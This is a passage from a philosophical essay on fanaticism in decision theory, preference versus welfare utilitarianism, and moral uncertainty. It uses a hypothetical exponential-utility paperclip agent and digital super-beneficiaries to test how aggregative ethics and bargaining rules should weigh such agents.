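Wilkinson also gave a version that needs only a weaker form of separability, which lets us ignore distant outcomes once we know them. If the background is independent of our choice and spread out widely enough, Risky plus the background dominates Safe plus the background. The argument then uses a principle Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one option isn't better than another given any possible answer to some question, it isn't better before we learn the answer. Risky is better before we learn the background, so it must be better given some particular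 background outcome. Since known distant outcomes are irrelevant, Risky is better whatever the background.

### Do the premises conflict?

These premises are all attractive, but Russell proved that stochastic dominance and separability can't both hold without restrictions. Suppose Earth and a distant planet each get 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the number of tosses a dime needs to land heads. A slightly worse game gives each planet 2ⁿ − 1 lives. Stochastic dominance implies that the first game is better on each planet, so separability implies that playing it on both planets is better than playing the second game on both.

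The pair of worse games can be arranged so that one planet gets a single life and the other gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1, with a penny deciding which planet gets which. Each planet still faces the worse game, with a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. But together the planets always get 2 × 2ⁿ lives, the same total as in the better games if one dime governed both. By dominance the two pairs are equally good, which contradicts the verdict from separability.

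Defenders of fanaticism can restrict separability to distant events that are independent of our choices. That rules out the coin trick, and Kosonen notes that the restricted principle still leads to fanaticism when combined with dominance. But the restriction needs its own justification. If a distant planet is irrelevant because we can't affect it, it is hard to see why a correlation should make it relevant.

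Wilkinson's second argument has a different problem, because dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false. Suppose one game gives 2ⁿ happy lives and another gives 2ⁿ + 1. By dominance, the second is better. But a fanatic values the first game above any finite number of lives, so every possible result of the second game is worse than playing the first. By Negative Reflection, the second game is then not better, which contradicts dominance.

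A fanatic who gives up Negative Reflection becomes a money pump. Suppose an exponential agent holds the ticket that pays one paperclip per toss. Once it learns how many it has won, it will pay a paperclip to exchange them for a fresh ticket, because any finite win is worth less to it than the ticket. Before the tosses, it can foresee that it will end up with an identical ticket and one paperclip fewer, so it would pay half a paperclip not to learn the result.

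The trap requires an unlimited prize fund. If the fund holds only 100 paperclips, the ticket is worth about as much to the agent as 32 certain ones. The agent then keeps a win of 32 or more and gains in expectation by exchanging anything less, so it has no reason to avoid learning the result. All the conflicts above also depend on gambles with infinitely many outcomes, and philosophers disagree about whether such cases should change our minds about finite ones. The principles are consistent if every gamble has finitely many outcomes. But the reasons people give for them, such as the irrelevance of distant planets, don't involve the number of outcomes.

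Some critics conclude that unbounded utilitarianism undermines itself. Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities assumes that the group's preferences satisfy the continuity axiom. If there is no limit to how many people might exist, their total utility has no limit either, and the axiom fails. In 2021, Zachary Goodsell proved a related result that doesn't rely on continuity. He showed that three principles conflict when the size of the population depends on a St Petersburg game: stochastic dominance, impartiality between people, and the principle that a group should be indifferent between two prospects that are equally good for each possible person.

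This weakens the case for utilitarianism but does little to support its rivals. Average utilitarianism, for instance, can keep the group's utility bounded, but it sometimes ranks adding people with miserable lives above adding people with happy lives. McCarthy and colleagues' argument for summing utilities also doesn't require continuity, so a utilitarian can give up that axiom and still have some support for the sum.

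### Numbers for infinite gambles

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, argues that bounding our utilities to avoid technical trouble with infinity is premature. The trouble arises partly because standard mathematics has only one positive infinite value, so a St Petersburg game and a 50% chance of playing one have the same expected value. Ord instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite values of different sizes.

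Each hyperreal can be written as an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord calls ω. To evaluate an infinite sum, Ord uses the hyperreal given by its sequence of running totals. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, these are 1, 2, 3, …, so the sum is ω, while 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. For a St Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility, Ord adds up the contributions to the expected value in order of increasing utility. Every prize contributes 1, and there are about log₂ω prizes up to ω, so the game is worth about log₂ω. A 50% chance of playing is worth half as much.

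The same method works for the exponential agent's ticket. This agent values a prize at less than ω if it contains fewer than about ln ω paperclips. Adding up the terms (e/2)ⁿ to that point gives the ticket a value of a small multiple of ω^0.31. Any positive power of ω, even multiplied by 10⁻³⁰, is greater than any finite multiple of log₂ω. When every agent's expected utility diverged, as in de Blanc's theorem, there were no totals to compare. Ord's numbers make the comparison possible in this case, and if the agents' units are comparable, the exponential agent's total is larger despite its rarity.

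The method has its own drawbacks. Ord has to drop the continuity axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities. Some sums depend on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals, and the order of the terms matters. Adding up the St Petersburg game toss by toss gives ω instead of log₂ω. The game is also worth more than any prize it can give, so someone might give up a guaranteed infinite good for a ticket that is certain to bring a finite one. Ord's best guess is that we should abandon the principle that forbids this. Any finite valuation would be too low, because a version of the game that stops after enough tosses would already be worth more.

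Ord accepts that the theory remains fanatical, since any ordinary positive chance of an infinite good outweighs every finite good. Similar problems arise with large finite values, so he suspects that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand of us. Taking the long shot might be better, but we might sometimes be permitted not to take it.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) responds to Beckstead and Thomas more bluntly. It treats decision theory as a tool that stops working when values are huge, and that people can set aside without being irrational. Someone who takes this view can ignore the exponential agent's enormous stake without choosing a utility bound or a probability threshold, but they would still have to deal with an agent that keeps using decision theory.

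## Should an aggregative ethics give way to such agents?

Suppose every premise of the original argument holds: exponential agents exist and can win nearly everything, someone has settled on a unit for their utility, and the policy that favours them produces the highest total utility. The proposer called such a policy optimal. The critic, who valued happy people, saw no reason to turn resources into paperclips. People who accept that value adds up across individuals can still take either side, because they can disagree about what to add.

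### Two meanings of "utilitarian"

A preference utilitarian adds up how far each agent gets what it wants, while a welfare utilitarian adds up how well each life goes for the one living it. Both assign a number to each individual, but the numbers can differ. If someone kicks a puppy and a dog-lover never hears about it, the dog-lover's preference is frustrated but their life goes no worse.

The exponential agent's utility and welfare can differ enormously. With 100 paperclips it has a utility of 2.7 × 10⁴³, but its welfare depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only experiences such as pleasure and pain. Objective-list theories count goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, and hold that what is good for someone isn't entirely up to them. If the agent is a machine that feels nothing, a hedonist puts its welfare at zero whether it has one paperclip or a hundred.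 If it does have feelings, it might enjoy its paperclips about as much as a person enjoys a good meal, and the hundredth might add very little. Its welfare grows exponentially only if welfare consists in getting whatever one wants, or if the agent's feelings intensify that fast.

In a comment on a post by Garrabrant, DiGiovanni objected to defining utilitarians as people who want to satisfy everyone's goals. Oesterheld argued in the same discussion that the word "utilitarian" causes confusion because writers on social choice nearly always mean preference utilitarianism, while philosophers are more likely to mean the hedonic kind. Utility functions have a fairly solid basis in the preferences of rational agents, and both Harsanyi's theorem and Nash's bargaining paper explicitly rely on that basis. Oesterheld knew of no similar basis for putting numbers on pleasure.

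This helps explain why the argument about the exponential agent sounds more compelling than it should to a welfare utilitarian. The argument adds up numbers that describe attitudes to gambles as if they measured how much good the agent receives.

To separate moral reasons from strategic ones, DiGiovanni also compared two worlds in which 99.99% of agents are paperclip-makers that feel nothing. In the first world, every agent has equal bargaining power. In the second, the paperclip-makers are shut in a box. DiGiovanni thought that, on many plausible views, we might have a reason to make more paperclips in the first world but not in the second. But if the paperclip-makers felt really sad about the shortage of paperclips, DiGiovanni would care about it even if they were shut in the box.

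Boxing the agents removes their power but doesn't change their preferences. A preference utilitarian who counts the preferences of agents without feelings therefore has the same moral reason to make paperclips whether or not the agents are boxed. Anyone who no longer sees a reason to make paperclips once the agents are boxed was responding to their power.

### The case for counting what agents want

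Welfare utilitarianism can also go against the wishes of everyone it is meant to help. Suppose Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. You can give them five units each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. A hedonistic utilitarian prefers the first option because the total is higher, although Sally and Bob would both prefer the second. Helping them this way can look like imposing your own idea of a good life on them.

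Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, argues for counting preferences. He imagines a universe whose only inhabitant, Chris, believes he has a duty to build domino towers. Nobody else has a view, so building them is in some sense right. Tomasik then adds Dorothy, who cares only about preventing domino towers. She holds her view twice as strongly, so he would give it twice the weight. Applying the same idea to any finite number of beings leads to preference utilitarianism. Tomasik likens this to the Golden Rule, because we want others to respect our wishes even when something else would make us happier.

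But if Dorothy's view can count double, an exponential agent's view might count 10⁴⁰ times. "Twice as strongly" also assumes a comparison that we can't make from the two agents' choices. Tomasik considers the related case of someone who would refuse even one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Taken literally, this preference is infinitely strong and would outweigh everyone else's, so Tomasik would treat it as extremely strong but finite. That doesn't help with the exponential agent, whose preferences are already finite.

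Giving simple agents less weight doesn't help much either. Tomasik is willing to give a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 degrees a tiny weight, but would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. This discount is sensible for a thermostat because its stake doesn't grow. If we counted a paperclip machine's utility at a ten-millionth, 16 more paperclips would make up for the discount.

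### Which preferences count?

Harsanyi was a preference utilitarian, but he left out antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, because goodwill towards someone doesn't require us to help them hurt others. Excluding these preferences protects people from an agent that wants them to suffer, but not from the exponential agent, which bears nobody ill will and takes people's resources only because it has a use for those resources.

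Some philosophers go further and exclude "unreasonable" preferences. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) mentions the stock example of someone obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. A preference for maximising paperclips would presumably be excluded too. But a theory that excludes such preferences needs a standard for what is worth wanting, which brings it close to an objective-list theory.

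Preferences we would respect and preferences we would reject can be identical in number and strength. Suppose a great many distant agents want a patch of desert covered in paperclips, while one conservationist wants it left as sand. If the distant agents' preferences add up to more, a preference utilitarian makes the paperclips. Now suppose the agents want, just as strongly, for somebody to suffer in that desert instead, and will never find out whether it happened. Most people would refuse however many of these agents there were, so they can't be judging by the number and strength of preferences alone.

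We could count only preferences about an agent's own life, which would exclude most of what the exponential agent wants. But this would also exclude some wishes that seem to matter. Tomasik imagines being alone with a friend's private diary. Reading it would go against the friend's wishes even if the friend never found out, and Tomasik is inclined to think that matters.

An aggregative ethics must also specify which agents to include. A veil of ignorance might cover agents that will never exist. A paperclip-maximiser that nobody has built would prefer us to make paperclips with the steel if we could make more of them than it could. If its wishes count, so do those of every other possible agent, including one with exactly opposite wishes, and these wishes may cancel out or have no definite sum. If only existing agents count, someone could change what everybody ought to do by building a few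 exponential agents.

### Lives that really do go better

A welfare utilitarian has more trouble with a being whose life really does go enormously better as it gets more resources. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They argue that digital minds could achieve this in many ways. Such minds might cost far less to keep alive than a human body, and might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. They could also enjoy things without getting bored or building up a tolerance.

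They might also feel pleasures beyond any we can feel. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal can benefit it nearly as much. The designer of a digital mind wouldn't have to copy this imbalance.

Most of these routes make welfare rise steeply but linearly with resources, not exponentially. Making a second copy of a happy mind roughly doubles both the resources used and the welfare. Running a mind faster brings nearly proportional gains at first and smaller ones as hardware approaches its limits. If a being gains a million times as much as we do from each unit of resources, that ratio stays the same however large the stakes are. A small enough fixed weight can therefore offset its advantage, but no fixed weight can do so for an agent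 whose welfare grows exponentially with resources.

The size of minds might be an exception. The best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build it, and a few giant minds if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. But to match the exponential agent, a mind's welfare would have to multiply by e with every extra paperclip's worth of matter, and nothing in their argument suggests growth that fast.

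*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals but then include rapid copying among the ways to create them. A billion digital minds could together outweigh humanity even if none of them gained more from resources than a person does. Whether the benefits go to one being or a billion makes no difference to the sum, but it may affect how willing we are to accept the result. Giving way to a billion beings with claims like ours resembles losing a vote, and is much easier to accept than giving way to a single being, whose life is also harder to imagine. Derek Parfit similarly argued about Nozick's monster that we can hardly picture a life millions of times better than the best human life, but can easily imagine millions of lives.

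If super-beneficiaries existed, simple total utilitarianism would require us to give them everything and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom find a compromise more attractive, in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Ordinary people might consider it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

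The first figure assumes that welfare is proportional to resources. If one being's welfare instead grew like the exponential agent's utility, and there were resources for a million paperclips, reserving 0.01% of them for humans would divide that being's welfare by e¹⁰⁰. A total utilitarian would then lose almost all the possible welfare by guaranteeing humanity a small share, rather than almost none as in Shulman and Bostrom's example.

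We might try to avoid the problem by never creating such beings. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued against creating "posthumans" whose claims would override ours. Some people would add that morality requires us to make people happy but gives us no reason to create happy people, so we do no wrong by not creating super-beneficiaries. In its strict form, however, this view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

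Other moral views allow people to keep what they own even if someone else would benefit more from it. But these views don't avoid the conflict entirely. If a state paid every citizen the same basic income, and digital minds were citizens who could copy themselves quickly, each payment might soon fall below what a human needs to survive.

### A small credence and an exponential stake

None of this gives the critic a moral reason to make paperclips for an agent that feels nothing. But the critic might have some doubts about welfare utilitarianism, and even a small doubt may be enough to give them such a reason.

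The most popular rule for moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is a number for how strongly the theory favours it. To find the option's expected choiceworthiness, we multiply each theory's number by our credence in the theory (how likely we think it is to be true) and add up the results. We thus handle uncertainty about morality the way we handle uncertainty about the weather when we calculate expected utility.

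Suppose someone is almost certain of welfare utilitarianism but has a one-in-a-million credence in preference utilitarianism. They can use some resources to create 100 units of welfare, or give the resources to an exponential agent, which will make 100 paperclips and feel nothing. If a unit of utility counts for as much as a unit of welfare, the expected choiceworthiness is about 100 for the first option and 2.7 × 10³⁷ for the second. Helping people would be justified only if their credence in preference utilitarianism were less than about 4 × 10⁻⁴².

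This argument is a version of Pascal's mugging with a moral theory in place of the mugger. It is a better reply to the critic than insisting that preference utilitarianism is true, because it requires only that the critic not be practically certain the theory is false.

The reply depends on two exchange rates, one between the exponential agent's units and other agents' units, and one between the two theories. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, doubt that moral theories generally share a scale. For example, an absolutist theory may only sort acts into permitted and forbidden, while some forms of utilitarianism only rank outcomes as better or worse.

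Preference and welfare utilitarianism are more alike than that. We could compare their scores by assuming that the two theories agree about ordinary people who want what is good for them. But that would set the unit only for ordinary people, and we would still have to choose one for the exponential agent. If we instead gave the two theories' scores the same range, the theory with a credence of one in a million would easily be outweighed.

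Even someone who lets tiny credences determine their choices might not make paperclips, because they probably also have some credence in the exponential utilitarianism mentioned earlier, or in a religion that promises eternal life. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, a donor is confident that a malaria charity will save a child's life but has seen some evidence that another charity saves souls from hell. If we compare the theories' raw numbers, the outcome depends on which far-fetched theory has the highest stakes.

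It isn't always clear that an aggregative ethics should resist such agents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine someone who is almost sure that insects feel nothing, but who knows that about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. She devotes nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't think this is obviously a mistake, though many people would find it fanatical.

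### Which rules are fanatical?

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) treats moral theories as voters whose votes count in proportion to our credence in them. In its example, a firefighting robot can enter only one of two rooms. The right-hand room contains one person in immediate danger. The left-hand room is equally likely to contain four people or none. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left-hand room because entering it saves two people on average, and 1% credence in a theory with a near-absolute duty to rescue the person in plain sight.

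| | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the right-hand room, against the theory it almost fully accepts.

Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options we start with, we can add theories with a combined credence of at most k that then determine the ranking by themselves. A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k, however small. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. So is maximin, which judges each option by the lowest score any theory gives it. Maximin ignores credences, so a theory that nobody takes seriously can determine the ranking if it gives low enough scores. The exponential agent's huge potential gain would not affect the ranking under maximin, but the agent's theory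 might if it described going without paperclips as an equally huge loss.

They propose two alternatives. A trimmed mean drops each option's highest and lowest scores, up to a set amount of credence at each end, and averages the rest. If it trims 5% at each end, theories with a combined credence of 5% or less can't dominate in this systematic way, but theories with slightly more can. The highest-median rule chooses the option with the best middle score, weighted by credence, and is not fanatical for any k below one half.

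Suppose someone must choose between helping people and making 100 paperclips, and splits their credence between welfare and preference utilitarianism. The rules then give these results.

| Rule | 1% credence in preference utilitarianism | 10% credence in preference utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Make paperclips | Make paperclips |
| Trimmed mean (5% at each end) | Help people | Make paperclips |
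| Highest median | Help people | Help people |

The trimmed mean has the same weakness as a threshold for small probabilities. At a credence just below 5%, preference utilitarianism has no influence, and just above it, the exponential agent gets everything. The median avoids this by ignoring stakes. If we have 51% credence in a theory on which an option is slightly better and 49% in a theory on which it is a catastrophe, the median favors that option. Szabo and colleagues therefore suspect that the best compromise is to trim a moderate amount. Their results assume that all the theories already share a scale, so they don't help us choose that scale.

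*Accounting for Context* (2026) builds on this framework and considers how the context of a decision should shape the credences. That could change the result under a trimmed mean or a median. It would rarely matter if we maximised expected choiceworthiness, because fewer than five extra paperclips would make up for even a hundredfold drop in credence.

### Theories that bargain

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the weighted Nash solution to moral theories instead of agents, weighting each theory by our credence in it. If there are two options and each theory's disagreement point is the option it ranks lower, then the option it ranks higher is chosen with a probability equal to our credence in that theory. Someone with a one-in-a-million credence in preference utilitarianism would therefore give the exponential agent a one-in-a-million chance of the resources, however large its utility.

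This approach resists fanaticism but isn't immune to it. Real agents have some alternative if talks break down, but moral theories don't actually negotiate, so someone has to choose the disagreement point, the outcome if they fail to agree. Suppose we have 1% credence in preference utilitarianism, and giving the exponential agent everything would reduce welfare by 100 units. The agent gets everything for certain if the disagreement point is at least 9,900 units worse for welfare than giving it everything, and no worse for the agent than giving people the resources. Disagreement would then be so bad for welfare that the welfare theory has little bargaining power.

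The result also depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once, as it did when two agents settled a small dispute and a large one together. Theories with exponential stakes would generally give up influence over small worlds in exchange for more influence over large ones. If we then found ourselves in a small world, the deal would not require us to make any paperclips.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence against their approach. They also dislike that a philanthropist who followed it might be just as happy to toss a coin to decide which of two causes gets a whole donation as to split the donation between them. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, in which each theory's own structure sets its scale. In the published version (2024), they left open which of the two is better.

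Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a different disagreement point. They divide our resources among the theories in proportion to our credence in each. If bargaining fails, each share is spent as its theory recommends. Suppose a donor is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If the donor spends half the money on promoting fertility and half on contraception, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories, so the bargain is to spend all the money on nets.

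If preference utilitarianism gets 1% credence and there are resources for 100 paperclips, the exponential agent starts with enough for one paperclip. It would trade this for a small chance of all 100. If bargains between the theories can include lotteries, the Nash solution gives the agent a 0.5% chance of everything, and the expected amount left for people rises from 99 units to 99.5. Happy people would then lose very little because of the critic's doubts about welfare utilitarianism.

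### Giving way for strategic reasons

Someone with no moral reason to make paperclips may still have a strategic one, such as avoiding a war or getting something in return. In versions of DiGiovanni's two worlds, one kind of reason is present without the other.

| The paperclip-makers | Moral reason for a preference utilitarian | Moral reason for a hedonist | Strategic reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel nothing, have equal power | Yes | No | Yes |
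| Feel nothing, shut in a box | Yes | No | No |
| Are sad about the shortage, have equal power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are sad about the shortage, shut in a box | Yes | Yes | No |

The first column assumes that agents without feelings can have preferences that count. A hedonist would give way in order to relieve the agents' sadness, which might not require making any paperclips. If the agents could never check, a convincing lie about the paperclips would relieve it just as well.

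Moral and strategic reasons can also support giving the exponential agent very different amounts. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of seizing some resources by force, we can avoid a fight by offering it a slightly better chance of getting them in a reliable lottery. A preference utilitarian who takes its utility at face value would give it everything, even if it had no chance of winning a fight.

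Some rules for combining preferences mix the two kinds of reason. Shulman and Bostrom point out that giving all agents an equal say ignores how powerful they are, so the powerful may refuse to take part. Weighting agents by bargaining power solves this, but it comes close to the view that might makes right, and it gives no guidance to someone who wants to help the powerless. Tomasik sees the same tension between weighting the sides of a moral disagreement by their power and weighting them by their numbers.

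We have a strategic reason to give way only if the other agent can affect something we care about and our giving way would change what it does. The reason is weaker if giving way would encourage others to make the same demand. These conditions might sometimes hold even for agents in separate universes. If an exponential agent elsewhere would create happy people because it expected agents like the critic to make paperclips in return, the critic could have a good reason to make some. The agent's taste for gambling could make it an excellent trading partner. The critic would be making paperclips for the sake of happy people, and should stop if the trade no longer produced enough happy people.

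The veil of ignorance doesn't by itself give us a further reason to give way. An agent that actually bound itself before learning its identity may have to keep its word, but the critic never made such a promise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The proposer could answer that impartiality requires us to act as if we had agreed. But that is a moral claim, and a welfare utilitarian can be impartial in another way, by giving equal weight to equal amounts of welfare, whoever receives them.
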